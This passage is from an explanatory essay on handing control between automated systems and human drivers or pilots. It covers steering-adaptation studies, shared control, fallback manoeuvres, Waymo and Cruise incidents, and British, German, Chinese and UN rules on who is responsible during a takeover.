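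The machine can do all of this without diagnosing the problem. An autopilot that has used 20° of its available 23° could display that figure. This would have given the captain of China Airlines 006 more than a minute and a half of warning before he disconnected the autopilot.

### Getting used to the steering again

Even when there is no hidden force, a vehicle may respond differently than it did when the person last controlled it. A driver might switch on the automation at low speed before joining a motorway and get control back at 110 km/h, when the same steering-wheel movement turns the car much more sharply.

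In the simplest model of a car, the car turns at a rate r = U·δ/(N·L), where U is its speed, δ is the steering wheel angle and L is its length. N is the steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel must turn for the road wheels to turn one degree. Dividing N by 7.5 therefore has the same effect on r as driving 7.5 times faster, so researchers can safely imitate a large change of speed.

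*Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (Russell, Harbott and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of handover in an experimental car at Stanford University. Kubota (2016), in an article for the university, describes a test in which 22 drivers steered along a straight and changed lanes in a run lasting about 15 seconds. The car then steered itself back to the start. Each driver made four runs with normal steering, ten with altered steering, and six more with normal steering.

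For some of the drivers, the steering ratio changed from 15:1 to 2:1, so turning the road wheels by 6° took 12° of steering wheel instead of 90°. Russell (2015), in *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, compares this to going from about 14 km/h to 108 km/h, and gives detailed results for ten drivers. On their first run with the sensitive steering, they reversed the direction of the wheel far more often than before because they kept overcorrecting. Reversals returned to normal only by the tenth run, after roughly two and a half minutes of driving in total, and the car's motion was still not quite as smooth as at the start.

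When the normal steering came back, the drivers made the opposite error and turned the wheel too little at first. This after-effect suggests that they had learned new movements and now had to unlearn them. The researchers had told them about the changes in advance, and they could try out the steering on the straight, so surprise does not explain their difficulty. Evidently, drivers can know that a car will be more sensitive and still misjudge how far to turn the wheel.

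Other drivers had steering that was heavier instead of more sensitive, as if the power assistance had failed. They hardly needed to adapt. Russell concludes that people steer mainly by the angle of the wheel, not the force needed to turn it.

The change in ratio was extreme, and most real cars become less sensitive at high speed than the simple model predicts. The test car never went faster than about 29 km/h, and all the drivers managed the lane change. The times would therefore be a poor guide to how long a motorway driver needs. Still, the result identifies a few seconds of actual steering as something that a mirror check or a clear explanation cannot provide.

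### Sharing the controls

Shared control could provide those seconds safely. Both the person and the machine act on the steering, and the person's share grows until the machine has let go completely. One way to do this is to blend their commands:

steering = a × person's command + (1 − a) × machine's command

In a gradual handover, the person's share of control, a, rises from 0 to 1 over a few seconds, whereas in an abrupt switch it jumps straight from 0 to 1.

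#### What a gradual release gains

When the autopilot has been hiding an imbalance, as in the aircraft with the weak engine, a gradual release reduces how far the aircraft banks before the pilot reacts. Suppose that each degree of unbalanced wheel rolls the aircraft by 1° per second, and that the pilot does nothing for the first two seconds. If the autopilot releases all 12° at once, the aircraft rolls at 12° per second and reaches a 24° bank before the pilot reacts. If it releases the wheel evenly over four seconds, the imbalance grows by 3° each second. After two seconds the bank is ½ × 3 × 2² = 6°, a quarter as much.

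The advantage is smaller for a pilot who has not noticed at all. After four seconds of gradual release, the bank has also reached 24°, and the aircraft then rolls as fast as it would after an abrupt switch. The four-second release therefore gives an inattentive pilot two extra seconds. The autopilot could provide the same two seconds by keeping full control for that long and then releasing it all at once.

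A gradual release is most useful to somebody who is already paying attention. They can feel an imbalance growing, or learn how sensitive the steering is, while the machine still has most of the control. People can adapt their movements quickly to a changed vehicle if they are actively controlling it.

#### Blended commands or fading forces

A drawback of blending is that the steering's sensitivity keeps changing while the driver is trying to relearn it. Russell and colleagues at Stanford found that drivers are slow to get used to such changes. When a is 0.5, the driver's movements have only half their usual effect, so steering with a ratio of 15:1 behaves as if it were 30:1. Over the next few seconds it changes back to 15:1.

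The alternative is to leave the steering wheel connected to the road wheels as usual and have a motor push on it with a force that gradually fades. A given steering wheel angle then always turns the car by the same amount, and only the effort changes. Drivers in the same study handled changes in effort well, so they would probably handle a fading force well too, though the study did not include one. This is a reason to prefer fading forces to blended commands.

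#### Who starts the handover

Trials of shared control suggest that the best way to divide authority during a handover depends on who started it. Driving researchers compared strategies that left the automation with different shares of authority during the transition. When the car had started the handover, the strategies worked better if the automation kept a larger share, but when the driver had started it, reducing the driver's authority worsened both performance and comfort.

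This makes sense because a driver who decides to take over has usually looked at the road and has an action in mind, while a driver who has just received a request may have done neither. The result supports releasing control gradually after a takeover request, and it counts against a car that resists a driver who has grabbed the wheel. But the comparison was about how much authority the driver and the car each had, so it does not establish how many seconds a release should last or whether a gradual release would help in an emergency.

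### When the person and the machine disagree

The strongest reason to avoid sharing control is that two reasonable plans can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose a car is steering 6° to the left to pass a broken-down lorry, and the driver, who has seen a motorcycle on that side, steers 6° to the right. With equal shares, the blended command is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, and the car drives straight into the lorry. Fading forces can produce the same deadlock if the car and driver push equally hard, and a slower transfer gives the deadlock more time to continue.

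Designers can let the driver overpower the automation. A force on the wheel also shows the driver which way the automation is steering, which an abrupt switch does not. But a driver who feels the wheel resist may not know whether the cause is the automation, a crosswind or a fault. And if the automation is giving up control because its sensors have failed, the driver is better off without its share of the steering.

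Sometimes the machine should resist the person's input. An autopilot that still had part of the control could have softened the first pull on the stick on Air France 447, but without reliable airspeed readings it would have had little basis for judging whether to do so. A car would also have difficulty telling a panicked swerve from a skilful one.

Mixed control can also leave people unsure of what they have taken over. The Tesla drivers who seem to have switched off the automatic steering by accident still had cruise control, which may have made it easier to think the whole system was on. Those cars split control by function rather than handing it over gradually, but a driver halfway through a gradual transfer could make the same mistake.

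People and machines can share control without confusion if everyone knows who is doing what. When a surgical team undocks a robot in an emergency, one arm can keep holding back bleeding because the whole team knows it is doing so and nobody else is trying to move it.

A car or an aircraft could apply the same principle by handing over authority at once and withdrawing its help gradually. The person would be in charge as soon as they explicitly accepted control. Any remaining help would fade over a few seconds while a display showed that it was still active, and it would stop at once if the person steered firmly against it. Before a planned handover, the machine should also remove any imbalance it can, as the 747 manual advised pilots to do with the rudder.

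A gradual handover requires a machine that can still control the vehicle for a few more seconds. A machine that has reached its limits, like the autopilot on China Airlines 006, cannot hand over control gradually. It should have started the handover earlier or, where the vehicle allows it, begun an automatic stop.

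## When should the machine not hand over?

A machine should keep control when its safest remaining option is less risky than having a person take over. For a car, that option is often to slow down and stop. An aircraft cannot stop, so it needs an automatic recovery or landing. Remote staff can help a vehicle that has already stopped, but they are too slow for an emergency at speed.

Bainbridge sorted the options by how much it costs to stop and how fast a failure develops:

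- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut down automatically.
- If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and then shut it down.
- If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, however much that costs.
- If a failure is slightly slower, people can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

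She gave the pressurised water reactor as an example of a plant that can fail within seconds. Such a failure comes without warning, so even an operator who had been controlling the plant would have no useful understanding of it. She thought the plant should not exist if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable and nobody can build a reliable automatic response.

Practised responses are harder to rely on than the list suggests. Bainbridge required that operators train often on a realistic simulator and understand the system well enough to cover every category of failure. If there are more actions than a person has time for, the machine should do some of them. Airlines come closest to meeting these conditions, yet none of the 13 crews who lost their airspeed readings before Air France 447 seems to have applied the procedure for it. Car owners get no such practice, so for cars the choice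 is mostly between giving the driver plenty of time to take over and having the car respond automatically.

### Comparing the risks

Let T be the time budget, and let q be the chance that a person who takes over in time still fails, perhaps by swerving into another car. If a late takeover always ends badly, then

risk of handing over = P(late) + P(in time) × q

The machine should hand over only if this is lower than the risk of its best alternative.

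The figures below are invented to show how the rule works. They use the takeover times from the earlier example, which average three seconds. The value of q is 2 percent, and the machine's best alternative has a risk of 5 percent. In the last column, the driver also needs three seconds after taking over to complete the manoeuvre, so anyone who takes over with less than three seconds left counts as late.

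| Time budget | Drivers who take over late | Risk of handing over | Risk if the manoeuvre needs 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 9.4% | 11.2% | 73.8% |
| 7 seconds | 2.1% | 4.1% | 21.5% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 2.3% | 4.1% |

The machine should keep control if five seconds are available and hand over if there are ten. The two options are equally risky at about 6.5 seconds, or 9.5 if the driver needs three seconds for the manoeuvre. A manufacturer that counted only the time to the driver's first input would hand over in many cases where the car should have acted by itself.

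Whether the machine should hand over also depends on what the driver is doing. If holding a phone slows takeovers as much as in the earlier example, the 4.1 percent in the bottom right-hand corner becomes about 12 percent. That makes the request a bad decision, although it would be a good one if the driver's hands were empty.

#### Asking first and stopping later

A machine can often do both, by asking the driver to take over and stopping if nobody does. A late driver then no longer means certain failure. If b is the risk of a fallback that starts only when the time runs out, the total becomes

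P(late) × b + P(in time) × q

Suppose waiting five seconds raises the risk of the fallback from 5 to 20 percent. The total risk is then 0.094 × 0.20 + 0.906 × 0.02, or about 3.7 percent, which is lower than the 5 percent risk of starting the fallback at once. This is the argument for the usual Level 3 design.

But the result assumes that q stays at 2 percent when drivers have only five seconds. If hurried drivers fail 6 percent of the time, the total rises to 7.3 percent and the car should not ask the driver to take over. Takeover experiments suggest that people brake and steer more sharply when they have less time, but none gives a value for q that a designer could use on real roads.

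The rule needs two more adjustments in practice. It has to multiply each risk by the harm that would follow, because a crash at 120 km/h is much worse than a bump at walking pace. It also has to use the alternative's risk at the moment the machine has just reached a limit. A car that brakes to a stop safely in 99 of 100 tests may do much worse when dust covers its cameras.

### Stopping a car

A minimal risk manoeuvre can end in the car's own lane, at the roadside or somewhere safer, such as a car park. Stopping in lane is easiest for the machine, because it only has to brake and keep to the lane. From 120 km/h, braking at a firm but controlled 4 metres per second squared takes about 8 seconds and 139 metres. Reaching the hard shoulder may take longer and require a lane change, which is difficult for a car that has just lost a sensor.

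A car standing in a motorway lane is a hazard. The Teslas in the US regulator's records hit parked emergency vehicles that should have been visible for several seconds, often with flashing lights. When a car stops in lane because its driver did not respond, it depends on every driver behind to notice and avoid it. On a quiet city street, the same stop may only delay traffic by a few minutes. Because the risk of stopping depends so much on the road, a single figure for it would be wrong almost everywhere.

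Pulling over can also be more dangerous than staying put. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Because the robotaxi had not correctly detected where she was, it then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. It should have stayed where it was, although moving out of traffic is sensible after most collisions. Cruise later lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly.

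Recalls by Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US robotaxi service, show two more ways a stop can go wrong. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described a defect in which a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the other recall, in which Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report also mentions features intended to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. A car that waits too long can block an ambulance, and one that leaves too early can hit a child, so no simple rule such as "if in doubt, stand still" covers both cases.

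Cities have to deal with the cars that stand still. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that California rules announced in April 2026 let local officials keep driverless cars out of certain areas during emergencies. This reduces the number of cars that might stop in front of a fire engine, but it doesn't help with a car already inside the area when the emergency begins.

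### Recovering and landing aircraft automatically

One of the clearest successes is in fighter aircraft. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with a system that prevents them from flying into the ground. The computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

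The system waits until almost the last moment at which the pull-up would still work, because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off anything that kept interfering. A warning at that point would be useless, since the pilot would have a second or two to respond and might be unconscious. During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out.

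The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Some of them might have recovered without it, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive probably would not have. In the decision rule, P(late) was close to 100 percent, and the alternative was a short, standard manoeuvre into empty sky. A car that swerves automatically rarely has so much room. The system has limits, because its terrain map does not show other aircraft and a pull-up needs enough speed.

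The pilot still has to take back control afterwards, and may only just have woken up. But by then the aircraft is climbing away from the ground, so the pilot has more time than before.

#### Landing without a pilot

Small aircraft often carry one pilot, and if that pilot collapses, the passengers may not know how to land. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, takes over if a passenger presses a button or the system detects that the pilot is not responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length. It then announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

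The first use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure near Denver. The operator said the system switched itself on and the two pilots, who had put on oxygen masks, decided to leave it on. It landed the aircraft safely. The flight shows that the system can land an aircraft in an emergency, but because both pilots were conscious and could have intervened, it doesn't show how often the system will save people when nobody on board can fly.

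Autoland does not steer around other aircraft, so it relies on air traffic controllers and other pilots to hear its announcement and keep its path clear. In a single-engined aircraft it also needs a running engine, so a pilot whose engine has failed over mountains still has to find somewhere to land.

#### Doing very little

The best alternative to handing over can be simple. Air France 447 would have held its height fairly well for most of a minute without any pilot input, and its attitude instruments were working. A backup mode that kept the wings level and held the usual cruise attitude and thrust might have given the crew time to find the right procedure. Nobody tested such a mode in that situation, and it would have needed to detect when the attitude readings were also wrong.

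### A second machine

A machine can hand over to another machine instead of a person. Airliners that land automatically in fog use two or more autopilot channels, and if one fails close to the ground, the others continue the landing. The pilots would have only seconds to take over, often without being able to see the runway, so this is a good example of the automatic response that Bainbridge recommended.

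The benefit of a second system depends on whether the two systems fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 trips. If the failures are independent, both systems fail on the same trip once in a million. But if a tenth of the failures have a cause that affects both systems, such as ice, glare or the same programming error, both will fail about once in 10,000 trips, which is a hundred times as often.

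On Air France 447, ice blocked the separate airspeed probes at about the same time, so they could not back each other up. A useful backup would have relied on something else, such as attitude and thrust.

Two machines can also give conflicting results while both appear to be working. If one detects an obstacle and the other does not, a third can break the tie, or the car can take the more cautious action. Caution works better for braking than for steering, where neither direction is safe by default. Every false alarm from either system also causes an unnecessary stop, so a backup can make a car less likely to hit something but more likely to stop in the road.

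### Help from a distance

Robotaxis have no driver to call back, but their operators employ people who can help over a data connection. A remote assistant answers a question or suggests a route while the car keeps driving itself, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes. Draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (2025) listed requirements, qualifications and training for both jobs.

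Waymo has mainly used remote assistants. When California first allowed it to test without drivers in 2018, they could speak to passengers and recommend how a car should proceed when its software could not interpret a situation. Because of transmission delays, they did not drive the cars, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Waymo Gets Green Light For Robot Cars In California; No Humans Needed*.

At 120 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres during a half-second transmission lag. The remote worker then needs time to understand the scene, having usually been looking at a different car or at nothing in particular, and is more out of the loop than any driver in a simulator. In the experiment cited earlier, people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video just to reconstruct the layout of the traffic, and in that time the car would travel between 230 and 670 metres. A remote worker can therefore help after the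 car has stopped, but the car must be able to stop by itself.

Remote staff also see only what the car transmits. If low sun blinds the cameras, they can't see the road either. They cannot feel the car skid, look around a parked lorry or easily ask a police officer what a hand signal meant. But when the picture is clear and the machine misinterprets it, a person viewing it may correct the mistake at once. Remote help is therefore better at fixing errors of judgement than failures of perception, as long as something triggers a request for help.

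#### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars came to a standstill at junctions. Waymo said afterwards that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars sent so many requests during the outage that answers were delayed, which added to the congestion.

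A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have long waits whenever one event makes many cars ask for help at once, so the waits will be longest when the streets are most disrupted. To use invented numbers, suppose 50 assistants each handle two requests a minute, or 100 in total. If 3,000 cars each ask about once an hour, they make 50 requests a minute and hardly anyone waits. But if a power cut makes 1,000 of the cars ask at once, the last one waits ten minutes.

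Letting the cars handle more of these cases themselves, or moving them off the main roads before they need help, is cheaper than hiring enough staff for the worst hour. Both options shift some risk back to the machine. A car that no longer waits for a person to confirm its decision at a dark signal clears the junction sooner, but nobody catches its mistake if it misreads the crossing traffic.

### California's freeway ban

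In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to the evidence made public, which does not mention remote staff, the cars' driving was at fault. The case is still relevant to handovers because the cars apparently carried on when they should have stopped or asked for help.

Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and on 18 May seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). One passenger, Elliot Slade, was about five minutes into a journey along Highway 101 and had no means of driving the car. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that the car went through the cones and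 sped up, and that police followed it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in June, Waymo gave two possible reasons for the defect. The cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard. A car that fails to recognise the zone gives no warning, so neither a fallback nor a remote assistant can help unless something else detects the problem. A wrong priority is more like a misapplied decision rule, because the car treats entering the closure as the safer option.

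By 29 June, Waymo had changed the software on every car capable of driverless operation. According to the NHTSA report, it had also made changes to identify planned construction zones better and to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car entered one. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and resumed them in late July.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A patrol vehicle moved to block it, and the robotaxi changed lanes and slowed down, according to a newspaper account relayed in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026). A remote assistant might have been able to slow the car with a message instead.

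The ban took effect on 11 November. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, as saying the department had found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones where people were working. Groveman also referred to the incidents on 18 May. In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026), he added that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

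It is unclear from Groveman's published statements whether any of the four cars requested help in November, whether an assistant answered, or whether anyone at Waymo noticed what was happening. So the ban does not prove that remote assistance failed, though remote staff may still have been involved. The extra remote capability announced in June did not keep the cars out of the closure. It may have helped them leave sooner, but a count of incursions would not show that.

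Before it lifts the ban, the department also wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. More assistants would not obviously satisfy this condition, because the cars have to detect the hazard first.

#### A good average and a bad case

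Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or worse. It also says the November construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the company's figures along with a caution from Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the software keeps changing, so miles driven by earlier versions may be of little use in judging the current one.

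The averages and the ban are compatible because a car can be much safer than a person overall but worse near roadworks, and most of those miles were presumably uneventful. Thirteen incursions in the spring and three more in November are too few to estimate how often one would kill a worker. But the decision to carry on, stop or call somebody has to be based on the risk in the current situation, which can't be determined from an average over every road.

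After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other cities too and continued testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, so there was again someone who could take over. These specialists are much better placed to do so than a commuter who has been reading, because they are paid to watch the road and know that the system has a particular weakness. But even they may become less attentive if the cars handle hundreds of roadworks correctly.

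### Are carmakers keeping the driver on call?

Carmakers are divided over Level 3, and few people can buy it. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later in the United States. In January 2026 the company confirmed it was leaving the system out of the revised S-Class for the time being, after reports of weak demand and high costs. According to Reuters, Stellantis had shelved its own Level 3 system by August 2025 for similar reasons.

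Other companies have announced plans to enter the market. General Motors said in October 2025 that it would offer motorway driving that does not require the driver to watch the road, starting with an electric Cadillac in 2028. In January 2026, Ford announced a similar goal for 2028. In December 2025, China approved two Level 3 models for use on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing, one at up to 80 km/h and the other at up to 50 km/h.

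Carmakers have missed many target dates for automated driving, so their announcements are weaker evidence than cars on sale. The existing market is small. In figures that run to at least November 2025, the California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, but only one with a permit to deploy a Level 3 vehicle.

The withdrawals were reportedly for commercial reasons and do not show that drivers failed to take over safely. Those reasons follow partly from the design. A Level 3 car needs sensors, brakes and steering good enough to drive unsupervised and to keep the car safe while the driver gets ready to take over. Mercedes initially limited its system to 60 km/h on suitable motorways, so owners paid for expensive equipment they could use mainly in traffic jams. A Level 2 system works on more roads and costs less because the driver watches for whatever the system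 misses.

Moving from Level 3 back to Level 2 still leaves the driver to intervene when the system fails, but without the right to look away and usually without the promised warning. For someone who watches the road, this may be safer than an occasional request to take over after half an hour of reading. The Autopilot crash records suggest that many people do not watch, and for them a Level 3 car that can stop by itself would be the better design.

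Robotaxi companies have removed the driver. This avoids the problem of calling back somebody who is reading or asleep, but the car must then find a safe place to stop whenever it can't continue. Once a car can do that reliably, a manufacturer could put the same fallback in a private car and make takeover optional. The driver could take over to avoid waiting at the roadside, or safely ignore the request.

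## Who is responsible during a handover?

Responsibility during a handover depends on the country and the machine. Under a 2024 British law, a person in a self-driving car is not responsible for how it drives until the warning period ends or they take control. In Germany, the same person is legally the driver throughout and must take over without delay once the car asks. After an air crash or a failed operation, courts have to work out how responsibility was divided.

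Responsibility can pass to the driver in an instant, but the driver's ability to act takes seconds to return. If responsibility passed as soon as the takeover request sounded and the car hit somebody a second or two later, many drivers would be responsible for a crash they had no time to prevent. Waiting for the driver's first input is only somewhat fairer, because people often grab the wheel before they know what is in the next lane. But if the manufacturer stayed responsible until the steering had fully settled, it would also be responsible for swerves that the driver chose to make.

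### Does the threat of blame keep people attentive?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over what happened. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The crash of Air France 447 was one of her examples.

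German politicians had a similar argument when the government proposed its law on automated driving. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, objected that the bill shifted the remaining risks heavily onto the driver, according to a document published by the Bundestag. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) complained in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill did not define how early a takeover request had to come.

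The usual reply is that a clear duty keeps users attentive. People who know they will be held responsible for missing a request to take over have a reason to stay awake, remain in the driver's seat and keep their hands fairly free. If nobody in the car were responsible, some people would move to the back seat. With a clear duty, people also know in advance who has to act, which should make it less likely that everyone assumes somebody else is in control.

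Driver-assistance systems give some idea of how well holding people responsible gets them to supervise a machine, because the United Nations rules for these systems leave responsibility with the driver at all times. The Autopilot crash records show that some drivers fail to supervise despite this duty, but the records don't include any crashes that the duty prevented.

The German Road Safety Council accepts in *Psychologische Anforderungen an die Nutzung automatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (2022) that drivers must be able to take over whenever the car signals them to. It also points out that the technical division of work between car and driver does not match the mental demands on the driver. A driver with almost nothing to do may find it harder to stay ready than one who is steering.

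A duty can therefore influence what people do before a request, such as whether they drink or go to sleep, but can do little to shorten the time they need to put down a magazine and understand the traffic. This is a good reason to hold users responsible for staying available, and manufacturers responsible for how the car drives while an available user is taking over.

### What the car has to do first

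UN Regulation No. 157, the rule on automated lane keeping, determines whether a manufacturer can get a car approved. It leaves the rules on driver behaviour to individual countries, so it doesn't settle who is to blame. But it does specify what the car must do before and after a takeover request. The United Nations text sets out this sequence:

- **At the start of the request**, the car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Films and games on its built-in screens stop.
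- **Within 4 seconds**, the request becomes more insistent and, if the car is moving, includes a vibration or another warning the driver can feel.
- **After 10 seconds at the earliest**, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over.
- **During the manoeuvre**, the car puts on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

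The car keeps driving itself while it waits for the driver to take over. After an ordinary request, it has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, but in a severe failure it may begin to stop at once. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or steer to avoid it instead of relying on the driver.

In an emergency, an autonomous car may delay giving up control until the danger has passed. It can also weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. A driver could therefore have both hands on the wheel without being fully in control, so a court that asked only who was holding the wheel might blame the wrong party.

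#### Checking that the driver is available

The car must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. At least two must have appeared in the previous 30 seconds. If they have not, the car gives a separate warning, and if this continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover.

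A driver who fell asleep immediately after showing both signs could therefore sleep for 30 seconds before the first warning, another 15 before the request, and ten more before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, the regulation's maximum speed, the car would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. This is acceptable only because the car can still drive itself. If the car reached its limits just after the driver fell asleep, the driver would get the ordinary request, and if that didn't wake them, the car would have to stop by itself.

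#### The moment control passes

A driver can switch the system off by steering firmly enough or by using a dedicated control, which must be protected against accidental use. Braking or accelerating also works, but only if the driver is holding the wheel. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the car can confirm that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

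The car then has to show that the system is off. It must not switch automatically to another function that keeps it moving, such as the cruise control that apparently misled some Tesla drivers. The regulation allows, but does not require, some steering support that gradually fades. This is close to the arrangement in which authority passes at once and physical help fades afterwards.

#### A broader UN rule

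The UN adopted a regulation on automated driving, now numbered 185, in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts relied less on strict tests with pass marks and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that negotiators also amended the fallback and data-recording requirements before adoption.

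An inspector can easily check a ten-second rule, but a car may comply and still give some drivers too little time. A safety case can account for how drivers really behave, but a driver accused of responding too late may find it harder to show how much warning the car should have given.

### When responsibility passes to the driver

| Rule | Minimum warning | When responsibility passes |
|---|---|---|
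| UN Regulation 157 | 10 seconds before an automatic stop, except in severe failures | Left to national law |
| British law | "Long enough" to prepare and take control | When the warning period ends, or earlier if the person takes control |
| German law | A "sufficient" reserve of time | The user is the driver throughout, and must take over without delay after a request or when the need is obvious |
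| Chinese standard GB 44721-2026 | No figure in published summaries | Left to traffic and liability law |

#### Britain

The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the time after a request to take control the transition period. Ministers must impose requirements designed to make this period long enough for the user to prepare and take control, though the Act sets no specific length, and to ensure that people with disabilities can perceive the request. The car has to keep driving safely and legally during this period, give another signal when it ends, and deal safely with a user who does not respond.

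Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, contains the rules on blame. A "user-in-charge" is someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while an authorised self-driving feature is on. That person commits no offence because of how the car drives. The immunity lasts until the transition period ends, so it covers the seconds after the request to take over sounds. Someone who takes control sooner is no longer a user-in-charge and is responsible for their own driving from then on.

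Suppose a car requests a takeover and gives its user ten seconds:

- After five seconds, the car breaks a speed limit. The user is immune, because the transition period is still running.
- After seven seconds, the user takes control, but the car was already heading for a barrier and hits it. The user is still immune if the offence results from what the car did earlier, unless their own driving contributed and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.
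- After twelve seconds, nobody has taken over. The user's immunity has ended, but it returns if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with an unresponsive user, as its authorisation required.

The second case matters because a person can take control in a situation that nobody could recover from. The third protects the user from criminal liability for a manufacturer's faulty fallback.

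The immunity does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user can still commit an offence while the car is driving perfectly. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or anyone who has tampered with the car to use the feature where it is not authorised. This resembles the division suggested earlier, in which the user must stay fit to take over but is not responsible for how the machine drives. The immunity covers only criminal offences, and other law governs compensation for victims. The definition of a user-in-charge was not yet in force when the Act became law in May 2024.

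#### Germany

Under the German Road Traffic Act (text published by Haufe), anyone who switches on a highly automated driving function counts as the driver, even while the car steers itself. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over, and must do so without delay (*unverzüglich*) when the car signals them to.

The duty to take over therefore begins with the request, although the car must leave a sufficient reserve of time before it gives up control. The law does not specify how many seconds the driver has to respond or how long the reserve must be. German civil law defines *unverzüglich* as "without culpable delay", and a court using this definition would presumably allow a driver as much time as a reasonable person needs. Drivers cannot know beforehand how long that is, as the consumer federation also complained.

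The German duty also covers some failures that the car does not signal. Even without a request, a driver must take over if they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. If a car drove into roadworks without warning while the driver was watching a film, as the law allows, a court might have to decide whether the cones should have been obvious to them. In Britain, the user would keep their immunity for the car's driving because the car had made no request. The German rule gives drivers more reason to check the road, but it also means they can rely less on being allowed to look away.

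#### China

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The industry ministry published it on 4 August 2026, according to a newspaper report by 蔺 (2026), *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. A Level 3 car will have to monitor whether its driver can take over. The system must also be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. The standard sets out when and how the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

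If the driver failed to respond, an earlier draft required the car to move out of the way of traffic and stop, as Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported in February. That requirement is stricter than UN Regulation 157, which lets a car stop in its own lane if it cannot change lanes.

A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while automated driving is active, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The guide's author used AI to compile it and warns that it is not authoritative. The rule would cover the seconds after a takeover request if the system remains active until the driver takes over, but the guide's summary does not mention that period specifically. The bill was still a draft in late November 2026.

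The same guide describes an opinion on crashes that China's Supreme People's Court issued in September. Courts are to decide compensation under existing civil and traffic law, and victims can claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. If a driver's mistake and a defect together cause harm while driver assistance is in use, the victim can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller.

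### Proving who was in control

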